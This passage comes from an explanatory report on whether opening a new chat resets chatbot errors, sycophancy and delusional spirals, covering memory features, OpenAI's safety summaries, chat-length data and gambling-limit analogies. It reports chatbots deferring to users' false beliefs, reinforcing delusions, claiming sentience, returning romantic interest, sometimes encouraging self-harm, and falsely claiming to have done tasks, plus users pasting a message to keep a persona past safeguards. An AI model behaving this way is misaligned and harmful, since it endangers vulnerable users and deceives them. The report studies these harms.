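For now, both explanations lead to the same remedy, a complete restatement in a fresh context. The difficulty is deciding who should write it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), from the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft, tests a system in which a separate model works out what the user wants and rebuilds the conversation around that. The system worked well when the separate model read only the user's messages. When that model could also read the assistant's earlier replies, it picked up the same mistakes, and final accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on math problems and from 53% to 11% on programming. Both scores were lower than the assistant's scores without help (60% and 16%). Telling the separate model to disregard the replies did not close the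 gap. These were single runs on small sets of deliberately hard problems, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The same paper tested summaries on a full set of 107 database tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. With the whole history in the context, the model got 56.1% right. With a faithful summary after each turn, it got at most 53.3%, depending on the version. The researchers examined 340 of the summaries and found none that identified an error by the assistant. Rebuilding the context from the user's own messages raised the score to 75.7%.

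The advice to ask the model for a summary before restarting has a problem, because a confused model would write that summary with all its own mistakes still in its context. Laban and colleagues' one-message tests used pieces of the original instruction rather than a confused model's summary, so they did not test this advice. A user who restarts is probably better off writing the new request from scratch.

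Restating a conversation after a reset takes effort and is sometimes hard. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn conversations were self-contained, so most depended on something said earlier. In extreme cases, the assistant's earlier replies contain results that exist nowhere else. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* includes a simulated customer-service task in which the assistant runs diagnostic checks on a phone line. Three models solved between 68% and 79% of the cases with the full history, but none when the researchers removed the assistant's turns.

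### From wrong answers to harmful ones

Neither Shnaidman nor Laban and colleagues tested harmful requests, delusions or people in crisis, and both simulated their users. Shnaidman tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have, and excluded persistent memory.

Laban and colleagues tested some of the best models of early 2025, which are now outdated. The machine learning conference ICLR gave their paper an award, and its committee discussed this concern but still considered the conclusions relevant (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). Later tests support that judgment. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 among other models, found that models with excellent single-turn results could lose up to roughly 30% of their accuracy when the user's aims changed during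 the conversation. None of these experiments included OpenAI's current GPT-6 models.

Part of the result applies to harmful content without further experiment. If the weights are fixed and the new context is identical to a clean one, the model is as likely to reply safely as it was at the start of a first conversation. Whether that protects anyone depends on how safe the model was then and on what the user types next.

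Salmani and Lewis did not test resets, but most first replies in their adversarial conversations were safe. If a model's refusals have weakened, a new chat with the same opening request should return them to that level. Most of the decline came within the first six replies, though, so a user who kept pushing after the reset would soon weaken the refusals again.

If the behavior is present from the first turn, clearing the context changes very little. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) counted themes of inner conflict in chat models' answers to a series of questions. When each question went to a fresh chat, the models still produced 96.4% as many themes as they did with the full history. But the themes became more frequent from question to question when the earlier answers stayed in the context, and less frequent when they didn't.

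The closest evidence on serious harm comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected chat transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had newer models write replies at points in those conversations. In the standard test, the model received an excerpt of up to 20 messages, and in a variant it also received the messages that came before the excerpt. With 350 of these earlier messages added, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm after the user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

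More history also increased delusional replies by about 4 percentage points per 100 messages, and expressions of attachment to the user by about 6. Both effects remained after Moore and colleagues accounted for how often the model had already shown the same behavior. More history had no clear effect on sycophancy or on active help with harm. The added messages were the earlier stages of a delusional conversation, so the finding doesn't contradict Shnaidman's result that neutral turns do no damage.

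The self-harm figures, read in reverse, give a rough idea of how much clearing the context could help. Removing 350 older messages would prevent about a quarter of the failures (11.1 of every 41.1). A new chat would also remove the last 20 messages, which might prevent more failures, or fewer if the user had mentioned suicidal thoughts only in those messages.

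## What survives a new chat, and what protection is lost with the old one?

Deletion worked perfectly in Shnaidman's tests because nothing from the old conversation reached the new one. A new chat in ChatGPT often doesn't meet that condition. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new memory system in 2026, advertises that conversations can "start from shared context rather than from scratch". A user who opens a new chat to get away from a false belief may therefore bring it along. Conversely, a user can disclose something alarming in one chat and have the model answer the next one without that information.

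### How ChatGPT carries information between chats

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved short notes called saved memories. The model wrote them during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that picks out what might be useful from past chats. The 2026 version combines many conversations into one description of the user and updates it over time. For example, it changes a note that the user is planning a trip for July to say that the trip took place in July.

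Where both settings are available, one controls saved memories and the other lets ChatGPT draw on past chats. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food, without asking ChatGPT to remember it, and later asks what to have for lunch. When someone turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from them for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats. If the user later turns Memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats.

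To remove a particular belief, the user has to delete both the chat and any memory saved from it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less but doesn't delete the source. The summary that users can inspect may also omit details that ChatGPT still uses.

The simplest way to avoid all this is to use an unpersonalized temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user has to choose that setting before sending the first message, and the chat creates no new memories unless the user saves it. This fits a reset, since the user is starting a new chat anyway, but the setting can't be applied to the conversation that went wrong, which may already have created memories.

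### Memories that nobody asked for

ChatGPT creates most saved memories without an explicit request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,050 saved memories from the donated chat histories of 80 people. It searched the user message before each memory for phrases such as "remember" or "note that", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases (4%).

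Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share in a larger sample of 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Their keyword search, which allowed for typos and covered several languages, found no command behind 95.36% of the updates. Such a search will miss some requests, but probably too few to change the conclusion. Both studies cover the older saved memories. Dreaming is meant to work without explicit requests, so users probably initiate even less of what ChatGPT remembers now.

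Dash and colleagues found psychological information, such as the user's beliefs, desires and fears, in 52% of the memories they examined. They judged that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. This suggests that most are accurate, but an accurate note of a false belief still brings that belief into the next chat. Zaman and Hoque describe a related problem, in which a question about a passing symptom becomes a lasting entry in the user's profile.

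Asking the model to forget something does not reliably delete it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows a ChatGPT user sharing a fact and asking the model to forget it, and the fact reappearing in the next exchange. In Microsoft's Copilot, the fact disappeared from the saved memories and Copilot said it would not retain it, but a later reply mentioned it because it was still in the chat history. These are single demonstrations and give no failure rate, but they show that a verbal reset can fail in products people use every day.

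Even deleting the original message can leave its information in the chat. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user says that they live in Paris, and the model's later replies contain enough hints to reveal the city after the first two messages are gone. Ohrimenko therefore proposes a stricter rule, under which deleting a message also means deleting every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, every reply it wrote with those replies in its context, and so on. In an ordinary chat, where the model reads everything that came before, the system would have to delete all the replies from that point on. It would also have to delete any memories that drew on them.

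### Does a false belief follow the user?

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's claim can carry over to a new chat with a personal agent, an assistant that keeps its own notes about the user. The user made the claim in a first chat of five turns. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new chat, so only the agent's notes could carry the claim over. In one case, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and described a method for keeping everything. In the new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent told the client to catalog every item by that method.

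Across 16 models, the new answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. The second figure is high because an agent can reach the same view without any notes. The comparison could exaggerate the effect of saving, since agents may be more likely to save claims they were already likely to rely on. But when Mao and colleagues firmly told one model not to save such claims, its failures fell to the level of runs with no saved note, which suggests that the notes themselves cause much of the harm.

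In 38.8% of runs, the notes also gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact or a standing rule.

Newer models fail less often. On the two agent systems in the study, GPT-5.5 failed 71% and 53% of the time, while GPT-6 Sol failed 15% and 13% of the time. But a saved note still more than doubled the newer generation's failure rate.

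A new chat with memory can be worse than staying in the old one. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote short conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They then asked the model a question on which that misconception pointed to the wrong answer. The model saw either no earlier text, the whole earlier chat, or notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from that chat. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it could otherwise get right.

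| What GPT-5.2 read before the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The first row shows a clean reset, the second shows the old chat continued, and the other three show a new chat with memory on. On moral questions, the memory notes did far more damage than the conversation they came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern (1.6% with the whole chat, 40.2% with Mem0). In the protection formula, *r* can exceed 1 because memory can put back more risk than the reset removed.

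Mem0 produced this effect with very little text, an average of 1.3 notes, or about 47 tokens, per moral question. Bensal and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to what the notes leave out. The full chat contains the user's mistaken view and the assistant's objections to it, while the extracted note often keeps only the view. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or pushed back (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user then accepted the correction.

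It may be worth withdrawing a false claim before leaving a chat, even though an admission of error did little to restore the models in Shnaidman's tests. In those tests the original claim stayed in the model's context, whereas a memory system processes the conversation once and saves a note of where it ended up. Correcting the note directly should also help. Mao and colleagues found that editing it worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, although the gain was modest, with failures falling from 36.3% to 30.3% on one system and from 37.9% to 31.6% on the other.

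None of these tests used ChatGPT's own memory, and the users were simulated. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, came closer to ordinary use. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked several models for personal advice about situations where someone may have behaved badly. Adding a memory profile of the student made some of the models less willing to find fault. Measured sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For those three, the profile had a larger effect than the full two weeks of conversation. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

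Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *PersistBench*. When they gave 18 models a list of memories that included the user's beliefs, the median model deferred to those beliefs on 97.8% of objective questions. This isn't a rate to expect in daily use, because they searched for combinations likely to make models fail and counted a question as failed if any one of three replies failed. They also tested a strict filter on which memories reached the model. It cut these failures from 88% to 14% on average, but raised the rate at which models missed a helpful memory from 20% to 97%.

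### What the user and the model bring back

With memory switched off, a user can still carry the old chat over by hand. Pasting in a summary restores part of the old context, and a person who believes they have made a great discovery will probably describe it as one. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of placing one mistaken recollection, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, before a neutral factual question. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. The study was about memory, but the model receives both remembered and pasted sentences as text in its context, so a pasted sentence could well have the same effect.

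Errors that come from the model's weights also survive a new chat. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, took 81 wrong answers that a small Qwen model had given twice and asked the questions again in a fresh chat. Asking again corrected none of them, while telling the model the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%.

### A warning sign left in the old chat

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she has been thinking about suicide. The model responds well by giving her a crisis line and encouraging her to call her sister. She then opens a new chat and asks how to find a new home for her dog by the weekend.

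Many people ask this for ordinary reasons, and a list of local shelters is a good answer for nearly all of them. In the old chat, the same question would be alarming because it could mean that she is putting her affairs in order. The model could still help with the dog, but it ought to ask how she is. In a new chat, it has no reason to ask, so a reply that only lists shelters would be reasonable given the context it has, and would pass a test that scored only that chat.

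Ordinary memory might carry her disclosure into a new chat, but not reliably. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information, including health information, unless the user asks. It sometimes does so anyway. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found 84 highly sensitive memories across 46 users, under 1% of the roughly 12,000 memories collected. Some were about an active mental-health crisis.

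The policy makes sense for privacy, but it is a problem given the results on false beliefs. A memory system that follows it may save a user's grand theory as a project they are working on and leave out the crisis that came with it. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how AI systems respond to people at risk, lists both dangers. Memory can support delusions across conversations and fail to detect that a person's risk is growing.

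### OpenAI's safety summaries

The safety summaries that OpenAI described in May 2026 are meant to carry such warning signs into later chats. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should create a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI doesn't say how many days it keeps the summaries.

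In the example, the note might record that the user had recently expressed suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT could then answer the question about the dog and also check on her. This is close to what a good reset would do, because the model no longer has the rest of the old conversation in its context but keeps the one fact that should make it careful.

OpenAI tested the notes on difficult cases in which the danger only became clear across several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. As with the gains within single conversations, OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The tests also did not measure how often the notes help in real use.

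The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong note could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous or suicidal when they are neither. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies with the notes and replies without them. That makes constant false alarms unlikely, but it doesn't rule out rare ones.

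### Should a new chat forget?

People may reasonably expect a product to forget a chat they clear, and some clear chats for that reason. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents in which people wanted an AI system to forget something they had told it, including emotionally vulnerable experiences. They recruited only people who had felt this way, so the number doesn't measure how common the wish is. They point out that the temporary modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude protect a disclosure only if the user chose the mode beforehand. People in distress rarely plan their disclosures, so they are unlikely to have done this.

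Carrying a user's low moment forward can also be unkind. Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed people who use AI companions in *Before Bringing It Up*. One had started a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of an unrelated task. Another was happily singing karaoke when her AI companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier.

Turning off Memory doesn't disable OpenAI's safety notes, and neither does choosing an unpersonalized temporary chat. This makes sense, because otherwise a person could hide an intention to hurt somebody just by changing a setting. But many users already misunderstand what ChatGPT remembers, and a safeguard they can't turn off adds to the confusion. It might even make them less safe. If people come to believe that a mention of suicide will carry over to later chats, some will stop mentioning it, and the safety notes will miss the warning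 sign.

For acute danger, the case for keeping the notes still seems stronger. An unnecessary question about how somebody is feeling does little harm compared with a missed crisis, and the notes are narrow in scope and expire. That case weakens the longer OpenAI keeps them, so it matters that OpenAI hasn't published the number of days. Publishing it, and telling users plainly that a new chat doesn't erase signs of serious danger, would answer much of the objection while keeping the protection.

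The notes probably wouldn't help the sleepless driver, because his case falls outside the categories that OpenAI lists. If he opened a new chat, ordinary memory might even carry over his belief that he is invincible but omit that he hadn't slept for two nights.

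## How often do users start over, and who carries on?

People often open new chats, usually because they have something new to ask. Ordinary chat logs, including the large public collections WildChat and ShareChat, show where one chat ends and the next begins, but not why the user moved on. We therefore can't use them to work out how often people start over because a conversation has become unsafe, or to estimate c, the share of risky conversations that someone clears before the harm occurs. The logs do show how long people usually stay in a chat, and other studies describe what some users do when a chat goes wrong and what they think a new one removes.

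### Most chats are short

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) compared the lengths of 98,007 English-language conversations from ShareChat and WildChat. People chose to share the ShareChat conversations publicly between 2023 and 2025. The WildChat conversations come from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models and whose users agreed to let researchers collect their chats.

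Biswas and Lin counted response pairs, each made up of an answer and the user's next message. A conversation with three pairs has four user messages, and so four turns if the model answered the last one.

| Conversations | Median response pairs | Mean response pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini chats in ShareChat | 3 | 11.2 |
| ChatGPT chats in ShareChat | 3 | 7.5 |
| Grok chats in ShareChat | 3 | 6.2 |
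| All WildChat chats | 2 | 3.3 |
| Perplexity chats in ShareChat | 1 | 1.6 |

Typical chats are even shorter than these figures suggest, because the table leaves out chats with only one question and one answer, which have no response pairs. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ThoughtTrace* that such chats make up more than 60% of WildChat.

Neither collection is a random sample. People share chats they want others to see, which probably excludes most conversations about a crisis. WildChat's users couldn't create accounts, and its chatbot remembered nothing between conversations, as O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) explain in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. Every new WildChat conversation was therefore a clean reset, whether or not the user wanted one.

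Short chats limit exposure to some risks. In the adversarial tests by Salmani and Lewis, most of the decline in safety came by the sixth reply, and the typical chat in these collections ends before that. But a user who gets a recipe and leaves has not protected themselves from anything. A new chat is a protective reset only if it interrupts a conversation that would otherwise have led to harm, and we can't tell that from the length of the old chat.

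### New questions, with or without a new chat

*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows how often people change the subject when they can't open a new chat. The researchers studied 40,350 messages that 469 teachers in Sierra Leone sent to a WhatsApp chatbot over 17 months. The chatbot appeared as an ordinary WhatsApp contact, so each teacher had one continuous conversation with it. To find the separate threads, the researchers had a language model judge in order whether each message continued the current thread. A gap of more than 48 hours always started a new thread.

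By this method, 66% of the messages began a new thread. If the teachers had had a "new chat" button and pressed it every time, the logs would contain about 26,600 new chats, nearly all opened for reasons unrelated to safety.

The 66% figure depends partly on how rarely most of the teachers used the chatbot. The median teacher sent about three messages a month, so many of the gaps between messages must have exceeded 48 hours. People who use a chatbot every day may well follow up more often.

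People who can start a new chat don't necessarily do so when they change the subject. Jin and colleagues paid 1,058 people to complete two tasks of their own choosing with a chatbot, with up to 10 minutes for each. A tutorial showed them how to start a new chat, which they could do at any time. The study collected 2,155 conversations, which is only 39 more than one per task if everyone completed both tasks.

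Yet the same people often changed the subject. Jin and colleagues classified 12.5% of user messages, excluding those that opened a conversation, as completely new requests. That is roughly 1,070 new requests in the middle of a chat, compared with a few dozen extra chats. These users mostly left the old turns in the context even when they no longer needed them. However, ten minutes is a short time, and a participant who had just finished one task may have seen little reason to start a new chat.

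How users respond to answers they think are wrong is more relevant to safety. Biswas and Lin had a language model label users' responses to answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases, so many people are alert to possible mistakes. After disputing one answer, they disputed the next 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. Some of them were still disputing answers from a model that had its earlier mistake in its context. Laban and colleagues would advise starting again in that situation.

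Those percentages cover only people who sent another message. A user who gave up on a bad answer and opened a new chat would look the same as one who was satisfied and left, so the collections can't show us who reset.

*ThoughtTrace* suggests a way to fill this gap, because its participants wrote down their private reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies. A study could similarly ask people why they were starting over each time they opened a new chat. Without those reasons, researchers couldn't tell the few protective resets from the far more numerous changes of subject, even with a complete record of new chats.

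Users can also start over partway through a conversation. When someone edits an earlier message in ChatGPT and resends it, the conversation branches at that point, and the new branch leaves out the turns that followed the original message. Everything before the edited message stays, so this is only a partial context reset. It could still remove a bad stretch without making the user retype the useful part. A count of new chats wouldn't include these edits.

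### The few long chats

The averages are a poor guide to the long chats most likely to need a reset. Suppose 990 chats have 4 turns each and 10 have 200. The long chats are 1% of the total but contain 2,000 of the 5,960 turns, or 34%. The median is 4 turns and the mean is about 6, so a reader couldn't tell from either figure that some chats have 200 turns.

Suppose that everyone with a short chat opens a new one next time, while the other ten people continue their long chats. A provider could truthfully report that 99% of chats ended in a context reset, although none of the long ones did. If most harm occurs in long conversations, the resets have prevented very little of it.

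A chat that looks finished may also resume later. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used records of the web pages that a panel of US households loaded on desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Each ChatGPT conversation has its own identifier, so the records show when a household returned to an old one. Shi and colleagues grouped each conversation's page loads into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than an hour.

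They counted 409,133 sessions but only 263,008 different conversations, counting each conversation once per household per calendar month. The other 146,125 sessions, about 36%, were returns to a conversation that the household had already opened that month. With a two-hour gap instead, the share is about 33%.

The records count a return whenever somebody opened or reloaded a chat, perhaps just to copy an old answer, so not every return continued the conversation. But the monthly count misses people who came back to a chat from an earlier month. The study also excludes phones, where habits may differ.

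Users sometimes return to an old chat after opening another. When a household loaded a conversation, looked at a different one and then went back, the median gap was about 82 minutes. A person who resets a troubling conversation can also undo the reset by returning to the old chat.

### Conversations that became delusional

The best evidence on people who carry on comes from users who were harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or whose families did. The participants came from a survey, referrals by journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. In about half of them, the user and the chatbot developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as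 a method of faster-than-light travel. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages, or about seven turns, but the mean is 82, and one conversation has 5,067. The longest conversations in the 19 logs, one from each, make up 0.4% of all conversations but contain 5.6% of the messages.

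At least 14 of the 19 users opened new chats repeatedly, as their logs contain between 50 and 984 conversations each. The other five logs contain one each, perhaps because that was all the person shared. The user with 984 conversations averaged between one and two new chats a day for about 19 months. Another user had the 5,067-message conversation very early in their history and went on to have more than 300 others.

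Many of those chats were probably about ordinary things, and the study doesn't report whether new ones began in a more sensible tone. But it does show that a delusion can persist even when the user opens hundreds of new chats.

Some participants deliberately undid the reset. One had a sexual roleplay with the chatbot and asked it for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The user then pasted the message into several new conversations, revising it along the way, until the chatbot said the message had produced "emergent behavior". Moore and colleagues also describe rituals and coded messages that users devised to carry "their" chatbot's memory into a new session, or to check that it was still the same one. Fear that the chatbot would be erased came up repeatedly.

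Such a user wants to keep the accumulated context. They are unlikely to reset it as a safety measure, and if they have to start a new chat for another reason, they will try to rebuild the old one. In the protection formula, c is low and r is high.

But the sample can't show how often resets fail. Someone who grew uneasy, opened a new chat and thought no more about it would have had no reason to join a support group or send researchers their logs, so the study is bound to miss the people whom a reset helped. Its participants mostly used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, so the frequencies may also be out of date.

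### Does affection make conversations longer?

Moore and colleagues wrote 28 labels for the messages, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "the chatbot expresses romantic interest". They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each label fitted every message, given the three messages before it. It classified 15.5% of user messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbot messages as claiming or hinting at sentience.

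The researchers then had three people judge each of 560 decisions the model had made. The model's decisions matched the human majority's 77.9% of the time, but it applied labels too often. In the half of the sample drawn at random, it found 49 matches, while the human majority found 25. The overall frequencies are therefore probably too high. The model was much better at recognizing a chatbot's romantic messages, with one disagreement in 20.

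Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

Every participant in the logs expressed friendship or romantic interest toward the chatbot. (The paper gives the number who expressed romantic interest as 19 in one place and 15 in another.) In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

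Moore and colleagues wanted to know whether such messages go with longer conversations. For each message, they predicted how many more would follow in the same conversation. In simplified form, the regression was:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (label present) + d × (relative position in the conversation)

Here b measures how much longer the rest of the conversation is, on average, after a message with a given label. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient.

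This correlation doesn't show that romance keeps people talking. Because the regression adjusts for relative position, it mostly compares messages at the same stage of longer and shorter conversations. At the halfway point, a 40-message chat has 20 messages left and a 400-message chat has 200. A label that occurs mainly in long conversations will therefore predict many remaining messages even if it doesn't affect what the user does next.

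Affection may prolong a conversation or develop because the conversation is already long. It is also possible that certain people, perhaps lonely ones, both talk for longer and become attached. Moore and colleagues say that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. There were only 19 participants, all selected because something had gone wrong, so it isn't possible to separate these explanations using their logs.

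A randomized experiment on a different platform gives some support to the idea that warmth prolongs use. For *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with Agnes AI, a Singapore chatbot company. They randomly assigned 9,586 new users to either a warm, empathetic and engaging version of a model or a concise, neutral version of the same model. Over 18 days, people with the warm version had 24.2% more turns and spent 10.6% more time with it than people with the neutral version.

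A friendly tone seems to have the strongest effect on people who came for company. In the first session, users who opened with a social message had 16.0% more turns with the warm version, while users who opened with a task showed no significant difference. The social users also had 49.4% more later sessions.

Because Li and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the warmth must have caused the difference. But the warm version wasn't designed to be romantic, and they did not study delusions or any other harm. Each Agnes user had one continuous thread and couldn't open another, so the experiment can't show whether warmth makes people less willing to reset. It does show that a company's choice of tone can change how much people talk to a chatbot, so a long conversation is not only the user's choice.

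### What people think a new chat does

Users who notice a problem still need to know that a new chat might help. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought a chatbot's memory worked, using ChatGPT as the main example. The answers varied widely.

Some users believed the model remembered things only within one chat window. One said that memory exists "in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". The researchers report that people with this belief start new chats to "reset" a model that is stuck on a flawed instruction. They don't say how many did so, but it is the closest behavior to a protective reset in any of these studies. A new chat clears the context but not persistent memory, so these users may think they have cleared more than they have.

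Others thought their conversations became part of the model's training data. If a chatbot remembered the last hour this way, opening a new chat would achieve nothing, because the change would be in the model itself. Several interviewees said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the memory function.

A few came closer to the truth. One said the model adds the earlier dialogue to each new question, which is almost exactly how a chat works. Someone who understands this can see why an old misunderstanding keeps coming back and why a new chat might get rid of it.

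A larger interview study found even less awareness. *Ghost of the past* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 40 young people in China, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Despite its date, the paper discusses memory features that OpenAI released in 2024. Only five participants understood how long-term memory works. Thirty-five had never opened the panel where users can review what ChatGPT has saved about them. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything.

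*Ghost of the past* is inconsistent about how many of its 40 participants knew that the system was using memories in its replies. It says that 28 were "totally" unaware, but the next sentence refers to "these 28 participants who were aware". The number unaware could therefore be 28 or 12, though 28 fits better with the paper's summary, which says that most participants didn't know the memory systems existed.

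Some users make the opposite mistake and expect a new chat to remember earlier ones. O'Brien and colleagues looked for misplaced expectations in 11,429 WildChat conversations about programming in Python, and found at least one in 450 of them. They looked for eight kinds, including expecting the chatbot to remember an earlier session and expecting it to browse the web. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of the 450 conversations, and in some it falsely said it had done what the user asked. Users therefore can't rely on the conversation to learn what the model remembers.

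The interviewees in both studies were mostly students or recent graduates, and the questions were about memory and privacy. Neither study covered whether people would open a new chat if the model began to agree with everything they said. Knowing how the context works might not be enough to prompt a reset. The people who reset a stuck model could see something was wrong because the model kept following the flawed instruction. A chatbot that praises a user's discovery or returns their affection gives no such sign, and the user may feel the conversation is going better than ever.

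## How many people use a protection that is left to their choice?

Chat logs don't show how often people open a new chat to protect themselves. Gambling companies have better records of a similar choice. Many online betting sites let customers set a deposit limit, which caps the money they can pay into their account in a given day, week or month. The sites record who sets a limit and what each customer bets afterwards. Few of the customers offered a limit set one.

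### Limits that gamblers can set for themselves

One of the lowest figures comes from the online gambling company Kindred. *The effects of voluntary deposit limit-setting on long-term online gambling expenditure* (Griffiths, Auer and Hopfgartner, 2020) studied 49,560 of its players. Only 1.31% of them, about 650 people, chose to set a limit, according to a review of such tools, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024).

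That figure covers only three months. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) mentions another study of Kindred's customers, in which 8% set a limit over six months. Uptake was higher still in a one-year study of 39,853 accounts at six Australian betting sites, described in the University of Sydney's *voluntary betting controls are a bad gamble* (2021), but 83% of customers used none of the tools studied, which included limits, time-outs and self-exclusion (blocking one's own account).

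Heirene and Wohl (2025), in *Setting limits on expectations*, put typical use at 1% to 17%, counting only studies that use account records. They also report newer Australian data, in which 8.5% of about 25,000 customers had an active deposit limit in January 2024, compared with 16% in the earlier study. The 16% counts everyone who had a limit at any point in a year, while the 8.5% counts only those who had one at a single moment, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, although the paper calls the difference an apparent decline.

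Surveys give higher numbers. Gambling Research Australia (2022) found that 40.8% of regular bettors in one survey and 31.9% in another had a deposit limit. Most of the bettors without a limit (53.5% and 60.7%) said they were unlikely to set one. Regular bettors have more reason to set a limit, and Heirene and Wohl note that people who answer gambling surveys use such tools more than people who don't. A survey asking chat users whether they start over when a conversation goes wrong would probably overstate the habit for the same reason.

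It is unclear whether 10% is a bad result because, as Heirene and Wohl point out, nobody has said what share of gamblers ought to use these tools. Someone who bets a few dollars on one horse race a year loses little by having no limit. The relevant figure is uptake among people heading for harm, which average uptake doesn't show.

The evidence on whether heavy gamblers want protection is mixed. In the Sydney study, customers who took a time-out or excluded themselves placed more and bigger bets than other customers, so some heavy gamblers look for protection. But Auer and Griffiths combined a survey of 1,000 German slots players with the players' account records and found that those who objected to the country's compulsory deposit limit had deposited more in the previous month than those who supported it.

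Riley and colleagues found that many gamblers decline a limit because they think the tools are for people who already have a problem. Heirene and Wohl add that people tend to regard self-control as willpower, so using a tool can feel like admitting weakness. They compare this to former smokers who are proud that they quit without help. A chat user could easily think the same way about a button meant for people who lose touch with reality.

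### What happens when a company asks

A simple response to low uptake is to remind people that the tool exists. Heirene and Gainsbury tested this in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, with customers of four Australian betting sites in October 2019. The sites randomly assigned customers to receive either no message or one of three messages, sent by email or as a notification in their account. One message described the limit-setting tool, another said that most people who use it find it helpful, and the third promoted it as a good way to manage your own spending. The final analysis covered 26,560 people who bet regularly and had no limit.

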